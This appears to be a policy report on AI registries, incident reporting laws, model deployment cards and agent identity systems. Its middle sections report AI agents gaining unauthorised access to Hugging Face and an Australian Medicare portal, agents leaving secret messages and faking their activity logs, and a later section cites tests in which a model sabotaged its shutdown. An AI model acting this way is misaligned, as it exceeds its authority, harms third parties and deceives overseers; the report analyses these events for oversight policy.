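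A filing includes a security assessment report, the user service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for the assessment, which called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a manual check of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The banned content ranges from attacks on the socialist system to discrimination and breaches of privacy.

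China's filing requirement is, in practice, prior approval. A company whose model fails the assessment cannot complete the filing, and without it the company cannot safely open the model to the public. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after officials had cleared it. By contrast, Hadfield's proposal would require no particular test or standard, and in the EU a developer can release a systemic-risk model as soon as it is ready.

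China's registration process for applications is closer to registration in the ordinary sense, because officials have already assessed the underlying model. Application providers must also show users the model's name and filing number. If a model proved faulty, officials could identify the registered applications that depend on it. The EU's database of high-risk systems has no field for the underlying general-purpose model, so it does not connect to the EU's list of systemic-risk models. Adding that field would create almost no extra work for providers.

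Neither Chinese route requires an application to identify the principal behind each of an AI agent's actions. The CAC's 2026 rules on human-like interactive services, in force since July, cover chatbots that imitate people, not agents that buy goods or sign contracts on someone's behalf.

### What the lists have revealed

The CAC publishes the name, company, location and number of each service that completes the process. By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 generative AI services and registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February. For March and April, Digital Policy Alert gives 72 and 49. The totals at the end of April 2026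 were therefore

748 + 48 + 72 = 868 filed services

435 + 46 + 49 = 530 registered applications.

These lists give outsiders information about the industry that would be hard to gather in the United States. About three-quarters of the applications registered by the end of 2025 were added that year, compared with 60% of the filed services, which suggests that more companies are building on existing models instead of offering their own. The lists also show where the industry is located. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counted more than 200 filed models in the city, about 30% of the national total.

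The same article also shows how easily a register becomes a source of publicity, since a city gains prestige from a long list whether or not the models on it are good or widely used. The article credits Beijing's leading models with 1.439 billion registered users. That is more than the population of China, so the figure must count many people more than once or include users abroad.

The lists do not show how strict the CAC is, because they include only the companies that succeeded. If 868 services passed and 50 failed, the assessment is a formality for most applicants, but if 5,000 failed, it severely restricts the market. The lists also omit training compute, data sources and test results. Officials have much of this information in the filings, but outsiders cannot check what they do with it.

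The EU database cannot provide comparable evidence until the high-risk rules apply. After that, outsiders should be able to learn more from its public entries than from China's about what each system is for, and much more about how public bodies use AI. The Commission will know less than the CAC about how the systems answer difficult questions, because providers do not have to include test results in their entries.

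### Paperwork and behaviour

Critics often object that these registers record paperwork rather than how systems behave. An EU entry can accurately describe a hiring system's purpose even if the system rejects every applicant over 50. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but no field covers error rates or complaints. A Chinese filing does include evidence of behaviour, because someone must question the model and judge its answers. But the test covers a limited set of questions before launch, and a model could pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. Users may later ask questions that the test didn't cover, and the developer may change the model.

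In addition to requiring filings, the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI applications in April 2026 and published the first results on 6 July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). After more than two years of security assessments, the regulator evidently still saw enough abuse to justify a separate campaign.

The objection is right about what an entry can prove, but entries are more useful to officials than it implies. The AI Act allows national authorities to use the database when they choose which systems to check, including systems that providers claim are exempt. If 40 companies sell software for ranking job applicants and 35 of them claim that it performs only a narrow procedural task, an inspector has a good reason to ask for all 35 assessments. Without the register, she would first have to find the companies. Under the Commission's original proposal, she would have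 seen only the five that admitted their systems were high-risk.

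## Reporting what AI systems do after release

A developer that registers a model describes it as it is on the day of filing, before most customers have used it, so even an accurate entry can go out of date within weeks. Suppose a company registers a model as a chatbot in March, lets it read customers' email in May and lets it make payments in July. The model could now empty a bank account by mistake, although its size, training compute and training data have not changed.

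With the twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues propose, such a change could go unrecorded for months. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer decides how it will judge whether a modification is substantial.

Customers also use models in ways that nobody tested, and some behaviour is too rare for a test to find. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 conversations. The probability that a test of 10,000 conversations misses it completely is

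(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

so about nine tests in ten would find nothing. If customers then hold 50 million conversations a day, the model will do the harmful thing about 500 times a day. Only the developer, or someone with access to its records, can count those cases.

### The model deployment card

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI companies issue a "model deployment card" after each financial quarter, reporting how their models behave in use. Part of the card would be public, and the company would show the rest only to auditors or regulators. The idea came from a workshop in August 2026 with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies.

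The card has external measures, which cover what users and their agents do, and internal measures, which cover how the developer uses its own models. Officials could check some of them independently:

| Measure | What a government could check |
|---|---|
| **External** | |
| Misuse, and incidents reported to the police | Police can count the reports they received, but not the misuse that nobody reported |
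| Jailbreaks attempted, refused and successful | Officials can try jailbreaks on the public model, but only the developer has the totals |
| Cheating, overselling, honesty and reliability | Officials can test the public model, but not see how often customers meet the problem |
| Engagement on social media | Platforms have their own figures |
| What people use the model for | Surveys of users give a rough comparison |
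| **Internal** | |
| Share of code the model writes, its quality, tokens used, tasks completed | Nothing without access to company records |
| Escape attempts, cheating and collusion between agents | Nothing, unless an outsider notices |
| Number of employees with access to the weights | An auditor can inspect the access records |
| Response times, and how long models can run alone | Outside testers can measure released models |

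The measures of escape attempts and collusion would be the most useful to a government worried about loss of control, but they rely most on the developer reporting honestly. They also depend on how thoroughly the developer monitors its agents, so a company that reports three escape attempts may have better-behaved agents than one that reports 300, or it may have missed more attempts. A card would be easier to interpret if the developer also stated how many runs it had reviewed and how, and corrected earlier cards when it found something new.

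Hadfield and colleagues expect the cards to take little work to produce, because developers already have most of the data. They would start with voluntary publication, hoping that one company's card would put pressure on the others to publish, and they leave open a legal requirement later. Voluntary cards could make reporting a habit, but each company could define "escape attempt" in its own way and stop reporting a measure after a bad quarter. Regulators would need common definitions to compare companies.

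### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents in 2026 show how much outsiders could see without such reports. In both, OpenAI's agents gained access to another organisation's computers during internal tests, although nobody at the company had told them to.

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told the police but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face again while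 investigating a problem in its own systems. It announced the next day that its models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A deployment card for April to June, published in July, could have included that activity if the company had recognised its importance.

In the second case, the victim noticed nothing. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, has an online portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents that the government released to parliament in November:

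- **19 June:** an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gains access to non-public files on the portal. In the United States it is still 18 June.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
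- **11 September:** staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirms the weakness, rates the incident "low" in impact and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it.

Australia therefore waited 83 days for the email, 54 of them before OpenAI had recorded the incident and 29 afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day higher because it counts from the US date to the Australian one. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

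A quarterly card would not have helped Services Australia. OpenAI did not know about the access when a card for April to June would have appeared, and the next card would have come out in October, after the government knew. Cards can show whether such events are becoming more common, but the victim needs a separate and much faster warning.

Outsiders have also struggled to learn more afterwards. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis at OpenAI's request. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, whereas Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or how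 well it had investigated. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had not released the logs he had requested.

### Would the law have required a report?

California's SB 53 was in force during both events. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not require OpenAI to report either event, but a similar event after that date would raise the question of whether a report is required. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the two states define a "critical safety incident" identically. The table applies that definition to both events, assuming that the models were above the compute threshold. The last two rows give the deadlines that would apply if an event qualified, counted from 20 July for Hugging Face and 12 August for Medicare.

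| Test | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) | No, far too small | No, far too small |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt | No, nobody was hurt |
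| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |
| Deadline in California, to the Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | 27 August |
| Deadline under New York's rules, to DIGIT | 23 July | 15 August |

The only real dispute is whether OpenAI's agents deceived the company before or during the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. METR later found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show. The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

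The remaining condition is a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest to meet, because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries. A regulator could answer that the definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and that a small attack is evidence that a large one could happen. But on 10 August, 16 days before METR's analysis came out, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

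The Medicare case is clearer. The agent got around a government's restrictions, but the definition covers only deception aimed at the developer's own controls, and nothing published suggests that the agent hid its actions from OpenAI. These laws are meant to warn governments about dangerous AI, yet a developer might never have to report an agent that broke into many foreign databases, if the agent left an accurate record in the developer's logs and hurt nobody.

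Even if the Medicare access had qualified, neither state would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. New York's DIGIT may pass a report to "other governmental entities" but doesn't have to. California's deadline would still have been two weeks before OpenAI's email, so Australia could have learned of the access sooner if California officials had promptly told its government.

California also collects quarterly summaries of internal-use risk assessments, as New York will. But Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says large developers in California may specify another reasonable schedule. Under New York's schedule, a summary for July to September would be due on 30 October, after both events had become public, and would cover them only if the developer's assessment did. A company could therefore avoid awkward disclosures by assessing less, which is why Arnold and Llerena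 want the law to set minimum requirements for these assessments.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework with voluntary deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases. It promised to publish reports within six business days when they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible", so the incidents that matter most to outsiders have the vaguest deadline. The risk that criminals could exploit a weakness before the victim repairs it is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim.

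### Wider triggers and near misses

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that could change what officials believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would also require reports of stolen model weights and loss of control, even if no one has been hurt yet. Both of the summer's events would qualify.

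Aviation provides the best evidence for collecting reports of events that did no harm. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. In 1976, NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year from pilots, controllers and other staff. NASA removes names from the reports and issues safety alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

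AI developers could learn from one another's near misses in the same way, since several run similar tests on similar agents. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations. But anonymity is harder to protect in an industry with so few companies. A report about an unreleased model that attacked a well-known website would identify its developer to most people in the field. Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how often incidents happen, in both aviation and AI, because a rise may only mean that more people are willing to report.

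The main argument against wider triggers is that officials would receive too many reports to notice the important ones. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state does not want a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Data protection offers some evidence. In 2018, soon after the EU introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, Britain's data protection regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week, and a deputy commissioner said that roughly a third concerned breaches that did not need reporting. Those calls wasted staff time, but the rest were worth making. The rule also applied to nearly every organisation in the country, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

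The number of agents is a bigger problem than the number of companies. If one run in a million includes a blocked attempt to get around a restriction, a billion runs will produce 1,000 of them. Officials could not usefully read 1,000 reports, each written within 72 hours. A better rule would require developers to report promptly whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, and to give a quarterly total of the attempts they stopped internally. The deployment card already has a place for those totals.

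Someone must also read the urgent reports. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes. New York's register gives officials three contacts at each large developer, but OpenAI had no equivalent list of government contacts. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that California still has to decide how to sort incident information.

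The New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026) requires only a brief incident report. Officials reading such a report about the Hugging Face incident could not have told whether the agents had overcome strong or weak safeguards. Arnold and Llerena want developers to explain what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether there had been earlier warnings. They would accept a brief notice first and a full account later, to avoid distracting engineers during an emergency.

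A reporting duty also has little effect on a company that does not monitor its agents. OpenAI found the Medicare access because it went back through old runs, and a less careful developer would have had nothing to report to Australia. In August, OpenAI called for California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to watch for models that could get past another organisation's defences "and compromise the third party's confidential information". That wording would cover the Hugging Face case, but it might not cover the Medicare portal, where the agent saw aggregate statistics and file names that a company could argue were not confidential. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover the portal too, since getting past the defences would then be enough.

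## Linking an AI agent to a responsible person

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could eventually identify its agents because it had records of their runs. A factory that receives an order from a stranger's agent has no such records. An agent ID would help the factory find out who should pay by linking the agent's actions to a record of the agent and its principal.

### How the idea developed

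Much of the early work appeared in three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues argued that societies need to know who uses agents, and where, why and how. They proposed gathering this information through agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They also worried that an agent might create sub-agents by calling copies of itself or training another agent, and that anyone trying to stop it would have to find those too. The paper called for more research before anyone adopted these measures, because they could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

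Five months later, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed that an ID identify an "instance", which is roughly one user's chat session with a model. They chose the instance because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. An ID would contain a unique string of characters and attributes such as the system's documentation, past incidents and links to any instances that created this instance or that it created. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of one particular plane. The user's name would be an optional attribute, suitable only when the stakes were high.

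In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, all of which are hypothetical, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. If the telephone company records each calling agent's ID, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

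*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which had Hadfield as a senior author, gave more attention to the person behind the agent. It defined "identity binding" as confirming someone's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The link would not have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold the names and reveal them when necessary, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. In August 2026, the workshop that proposed the model deployment card turned this idea into a more specific design.

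### The workshop design

Hadfield and colleagues describe a system in which an agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to a legally responsible principal. The registry then issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", or PPID. Like a car's licence plate, the PPID does not reveal a name, but the registry can trace it to one. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty receives a different identifier, so a factory and a shipping company that dealt with the same agent could not match their records by comparing identifiers.

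Giving an agent a different identifier for each website protects the principal's privacy but makes a faulty agent harder to notice. Chan and colleagues imagined many websites reporting the same malfunctioning agent to the company that runs it. With different identifiers, those reports will seem to be about different agents until the registry matches them.

The agent also has a profile at the registry. The table gives possible entries for an agent that buys stock for a lamp retailer.

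| Field | Contents | Possible entry | Use to a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent bill of materials | Underlying models, tests they have undergone, agent's provider | Model and version; tested for resistance to hidden instructions | Avoiding agents with known faults |
| Principal | The legal person for whom the agent acts | The retailer's registered name | Checking credit, and knowing whom to sue |
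| Authorisation | What the agent may do, and who approved it | Orders of up to $50,000, approved by the owner | Checking that the retailer permitted the order |
| Additional fields | Intent, technical compatibility, details for the industry | "Restock lamps for autumn" | Noticing an order that does not fit |

A registry can check the principal's name against official records, but the other fields are harder to verify. The intent field records only what somebody says the agent is for, and the tests and documents may be out of date. Chan and colleagues found that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original system card.

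The counterparty decides how much to check. It may ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A news website might ask for nothing, and a shop selling a $30 book might confirm the PPID. A factory offering $40,000 of credit would probably want to see the authorisation and the principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

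A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a Chinese national system that divides this role between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security can match a reference number to a person, and the State Information Center can match it to that person's agents, but neither can do both. To identify an agent's principal, a legal authority has to get the number from the State Information Center and then the name from the ministry. Someone who stole only one agency's records could not use them to link an agent to a person.

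People from the organisations building the system helped write the paper. The paper acknowledges that both agencies belong to the same state, which faces no technical barrier to combining their records. It was written before the system's launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and gives no data on how the system works in practice.

Unlike Hadfield's earlier proposal for a public register, the workshop design keeps the principal's name private unless the agent discloses it or somebody traces it. It could also begin without a new law or government body. But it doesn't settle how an unpaid seller would get the name. Hadfield and colleagues say that counterparties could trace a principal by asking the registry, but also that escrowed data would be released only through due process. A small business might pay nothing to ask the registry but could need a lawyer to get a court order.

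### An order for $40,000 of lamps

Suppose the retailer's agent orders 800 lamps at $50 each, with payment due in 30 days. It signs the order with a private key, a secret number that only the agent should hold, and the factory's software checks the signature with the matching public key. The factory ships the lamps, but the payment fails.

| Stage | What the factory can learn | From whom |
|---|---|---|
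| The order arrives | The agent's PPID, and that the holder of its key signed the order | The agent |
| Before shipping | That a verified principal exists and that the agent may spend $50,000; the retailer's name, if the agent permits | The registry |
| The payment fails | The retailer's name, if the registry's rules allow it to answer | The registry |
| A court issues an order | The retailer's name and address, and the authorisation in force on the day of the order | The registry or escrow holder |

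If the agent will not name the retailer before the factory ships, the factory can insist on payment in advance. If the factory has already shipped and the registry will not name the retailer, the factory has to go to court. Many US courts let a claimant sue an unnamed defendant and then demand the name from a third party that knows it. A court order for the name would not have to expose the agent's dealings with other suppliers.

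To win its case, the factory must prove that this agent placed the order and that the retailer was its principal. He et al. treat these as separate links in a chain of evidence. The signed order establishes the first, and the registry's records establish the second. Kolt points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically. But the retailer or its provider would control those records, so the factory should keep its own copy of the signed order.

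The factory would sue the retailer. The order was within the agent's $50,000 limit, so the retailer could not easily deny authorising it. US law normally lets a seller hold a human agent to a contract made for an unnamed principal, but the factory could not sue the AI agent, which has no legal personhood. The registry is therefore more important than it would be with a human buyer. The model's developer is not a party to the sale, and the factory would have little reason to sue it over an unpaid bill.

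If the agent's limit had been $25,000, the factory would have a weaker case. If it had checked the limit, it would have known that the agent was exceeding it. If it had not checked, it would have to show that the retailer gave it good reason to believe the agent had authority, and the retailer could answer that one query would have revealed the limit. Sellers might therefore come to treat the "optional" check as necessary for large orders.

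A factory that wins its case may still not be paid, because the principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, as Arbel and colleagues note. They also expect a black market in "straw principals", real people who lend their verified identities for money or under threat. The registry would correctly name such a person, but if that person had only $500, the factory could recover at most 1.25% of what it was owed. A deposit or insurance would therefore help the factory more than knowing the person's name.

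### The same order from one of 1,000 copies

Suppose the agent copies itself 1,000 times and one of the copies orders the lamps. If all the copies use the original's key, the factory sees what it saw before and sues the same retailer. The Chinese system works this way when sub-agents share their parent's connection to the identity service. He et al. list this as a limitation because nobody can tell from the signature which agent acted.

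The factory hardly needs to know which copy ordered the lamps. But if the retailer claimed that an attacker had hijacked one copy, the court would need that copy's logs. The retailer would also want to know which copy to stop, because cancelling the shared key would disable all 1,001 agents, including those working properly.

One way to link an AI agent to a responsible person is to give each copy of the agent its own credential. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, an AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and gives each a digital token with limited powers. One copy may inspect the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A seller checks that the purchase is within the token's limits. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the token to the original agent and its owner.

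Separate credentials create a problem with spending limits. If each copy inherits the $50,000 limit and orders $40,000 of goods from a different factory, the total is

1,000 × $40,000 = $40 million

and every factory that checks will find the order within the limit. The factories have different pairwise identifiers, so they could not discover the problem by comparing them. The registry could prevent it by applying one $50,000 limit to the whole family of agents. It would approve the first order and refuse the other 999. To do this, it would have to keep a running total of what the family had spent, and every seller would have to report its orders. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system to track agents' genealogy and authorisations over time, but their outline does not include a shared limit, and it leaves checking optional.

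Copies may also exist only briefly. Hadfield and colleagues want the system to work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. The shortest-lived agents might stop running before a registry could answer a query about them, so they would probably have to carry a credential from a longer-lived parent.

### How to count agents

A registry needs rules for what counts as the same agent. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues proposed rules based on two-part identifiers. One part would name the system, such as a particular version of ChatGPT, and the other would name the instance.

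| What happens | What the ID would show | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two users run the same model | Same system, different instances | A fault in the model may affect both |
| A user reloads a saved session | The original ID | A user can paste the old conversation into a new session and avoid the link |
| One session is copied or forked into two | Two IDs, each linked to the original | Both may inherit an earlier fault |
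| Several instances merge into one agent | A new ID linked to those of the parts | A user can combine instances privately, and the AI company will not notice |
| A company fine-tunes the model | A new system name linked to the old one | Details of the training data may be private |
| The principal changes the instructions | The new instructions, if the ID includes them | A small edit can change an agent's behaviour completely |

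Rules for linking AI agents to responsible people work best when an AI company runs the agents, since its software can issue IDs and record the links. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can create or merge agents without telling anyone.

Gradual change is harder to record. Arbel and colleagues compare an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals remain. An agent may receive a new model in March, new instructions in June and new memories every day. A registry could require an update whenever the principal, the underlying model or the authorisation changes, because counterparties rely on these facts. It would not have to decide whether the agent is still the same one. Company registers similarly record a firm's new directors under its existing registration number.

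### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's actions and a human principal "thin identity". Their term "thick identity" means distinguishing one agent from another, which requires dividing AI systems into lasting units that each have a stable and coherent set of goals. Giving every chat session its own ID would not establish thick identity, because 1,000 sessions working towards one goal might be a single agent.

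Arbel and colleagues want thick identity so that the law can deter agents directly. If a Walmart employee attacks customers, the law can punish the employee as well as the company, which often could not have known what the employee was planning. A principal likewise cannot watch every decision an agent makes. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing a goal would avoid actions that could make it lose money or computing power, but only if the penalty sets back the same goal that led to the harm. In their example of identical twins, if Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour.

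It is hard to tell which AI systems share a goal. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. But the added wording may have changed the models' behavior for other reasons, and researchers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights. Two copies can also behave alike while pursuing different goals.

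The factory needs only thin identity to recover its $40,000. If legislators made principals liable regardless of fault, thin identity could also let victims recover for harms that no human could have foreseen. Arbel and colleagues object that liability does not deter a principal who could not have prevented the harm, but it would still compensate the victim and give principals a reason to buy insurance or use fewer risky agents. A registry can therefore be useful before anyone solves the problem of thick identity. Arbel and colleagues would pursue both kinds of identity through A-corps, companies that AI systems run and humans own.

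### Public, private and blockchain registries

A government can check a principal against official identity records and make registration compulsory. China's system uses official records for individuals and companies, but registration is voluntary under current law, according to He and colleagues. The system also doesn't extend beyond China's borders, so a factory in Vietnam might struggle to make two Chinese agencies identify a buyer. He and colleagues expect countries with strong legal protections to refuse tracing requests from countries without them.

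Private registries could start sooner than government ones and operate in many countries. Companies already sell agent identities, but according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), each uses its own format. A merchant dealing with agents that have identities from ten companies might need ten ways to check them.

A private registry may also have a reason to be lenient if the principals it checks are its paying customers. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It claimed to verify the policies but often made no checks, and a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from the certificate. Owners of dishonest agents would have the same incentive, so a private registry would need outside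 audits or liability for careless checks.

A blockchain registry stores its entries in a shared public record that no single company controls. The best-known design for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, it has three registries:

- An identity registry represents each agent as a digital token, which its owner can transfer to somebody else.
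- A reputation registry collects feedback from the agent's clients.
- A validation registry records independent checks of the agent's work.

A seller could read an agent's whole history on such a registry without finding anyone to sue if the agent doesn't pay. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that the standard identifies the blockchain address that controls an agent but not necessarily a real person or company. Because the token is transferable, someone dishonest could also buy an agent with a good reputation and use it to order goods without paying. The paper describes a partial remedy in which an agent deposits money in proportion to the business it handles and loses the deposit if it misbehaves. If the lamp retailer's agent had deposited $40,000, the factory might not need to sue, as long as the rules required the forfeited money to go to the victim.

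Other designs combine these approaches. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes keeping each agent's record both in a central database and on a blockchain, and linking the agent to an accountable owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would let an agent show a different profile in each field, such as finance or supply chains, and prove with a signature that it controls the right key. Anyone who stole the key could produce the same signature, so the registry also needs a quick way to cancel the key.

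The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US technical standards agency, could make these systems more compatible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has begun work on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The agenda of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative also includes agent identity, security evaluation and interoperability. This work is at an early stage. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, said it was too early to tell whether agent identity systems would be effective or practical at scale.

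NIST could build on Verifiable Credentials, a web standard for issuing, holding and verifying credentials. The registry would issue the credential, the agent would hold it and the factory would verify it. A shared format would let the factory check any agent in the same way, but legislators or courts would still have to decide who must register and when a registry must reveal a name.

### Proving that one is human

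Agent IDs could burden people who do not use agents. If a website requires IDs only from agents, a dishonest agent can pretend to be a person, so the website has to test everyone. Websites already use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and behaviour checks meant to keep out automated programs, but agents are getting better at passing them. Websites might next ask people for an identity document. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend collecting as little data as possible.

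A better rule would depend on the transaction rather than on whether the buyer is human. A factory that gives a stranger $40,000 of credit needs to know who will pay, whether a person or an agent places the order. It can ask every buyer for the name of a responsible person without making anyone prove they are human. A website that lets visitors read an article doesn't need anyone's name. This rule works less well for phone calls or online discussions, where people may reasonably want to know whether they are talking to a machine.

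Websites can also reward agents for identifying themselves. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an agent with an ID could skip the CAPTCHA, while one without an ID could still use the service but might be allowed fewer requests. Their 2025 paper also suggests separate channels for agents, which could be faster and easier to use than pages designed for people. Honest agents would then have a reason to use these channels, and websites could test human visitors less often.

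People who run agents on their own computers have a stronger complaint. If services demand IDs that only large AI companies can issue, these users will have to become customers of those companies or lose access. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the certificates behind secure websites, as a model for issuing IDs to independent users. A similar service would handle the technical part cheaply, but somebody would still have to verify the principal's name. The Chinese system reduces that work by verifying each person once and letting them link new agents without another check. This also helps straw principals, as He and colleagues admit.

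Honest users also risk false accusations. An attacker who stole an agent's key could send spam or order goods in the owner's name. Chan and colleagues warn that the owner might lack the expertise to show what went wrong, and they recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence. In the lamp case, the retailer should be able to answer the factory's claim by showing that it had reported the key stolen before the agent placed the order.

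## Bills to register AI agents in the United States and Estonia

The workshop design for agent IDs could begin without a new law, and each seller would decide how much to check. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants a federal register for agents that shop, bank or post on social media for consumers. Under his AI AGENT Act, companies that provide such agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and large online platforms would have to admit the agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed technical standards for finding and controlling agents. An Estonian bill would instead give a person's agent a code and record it in a central database.

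### A register inside a competition bill

Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and asked for comments, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026). He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. He is its only sponsor, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it, the introduced bill has the same main parts as the June draft. Both versions are 25 pages long, but some clauses may have changed.

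The bill's stated purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. Without such a law, a large retailer could block rival shopping agents and leave its customers with only the retailer's own agent. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) compares the bill to a 1968 ruling that made American telephone companies let customers connect their own devices to the network. Warner has proposed similar rules for social media since 2019, but Congress has not adopted them.

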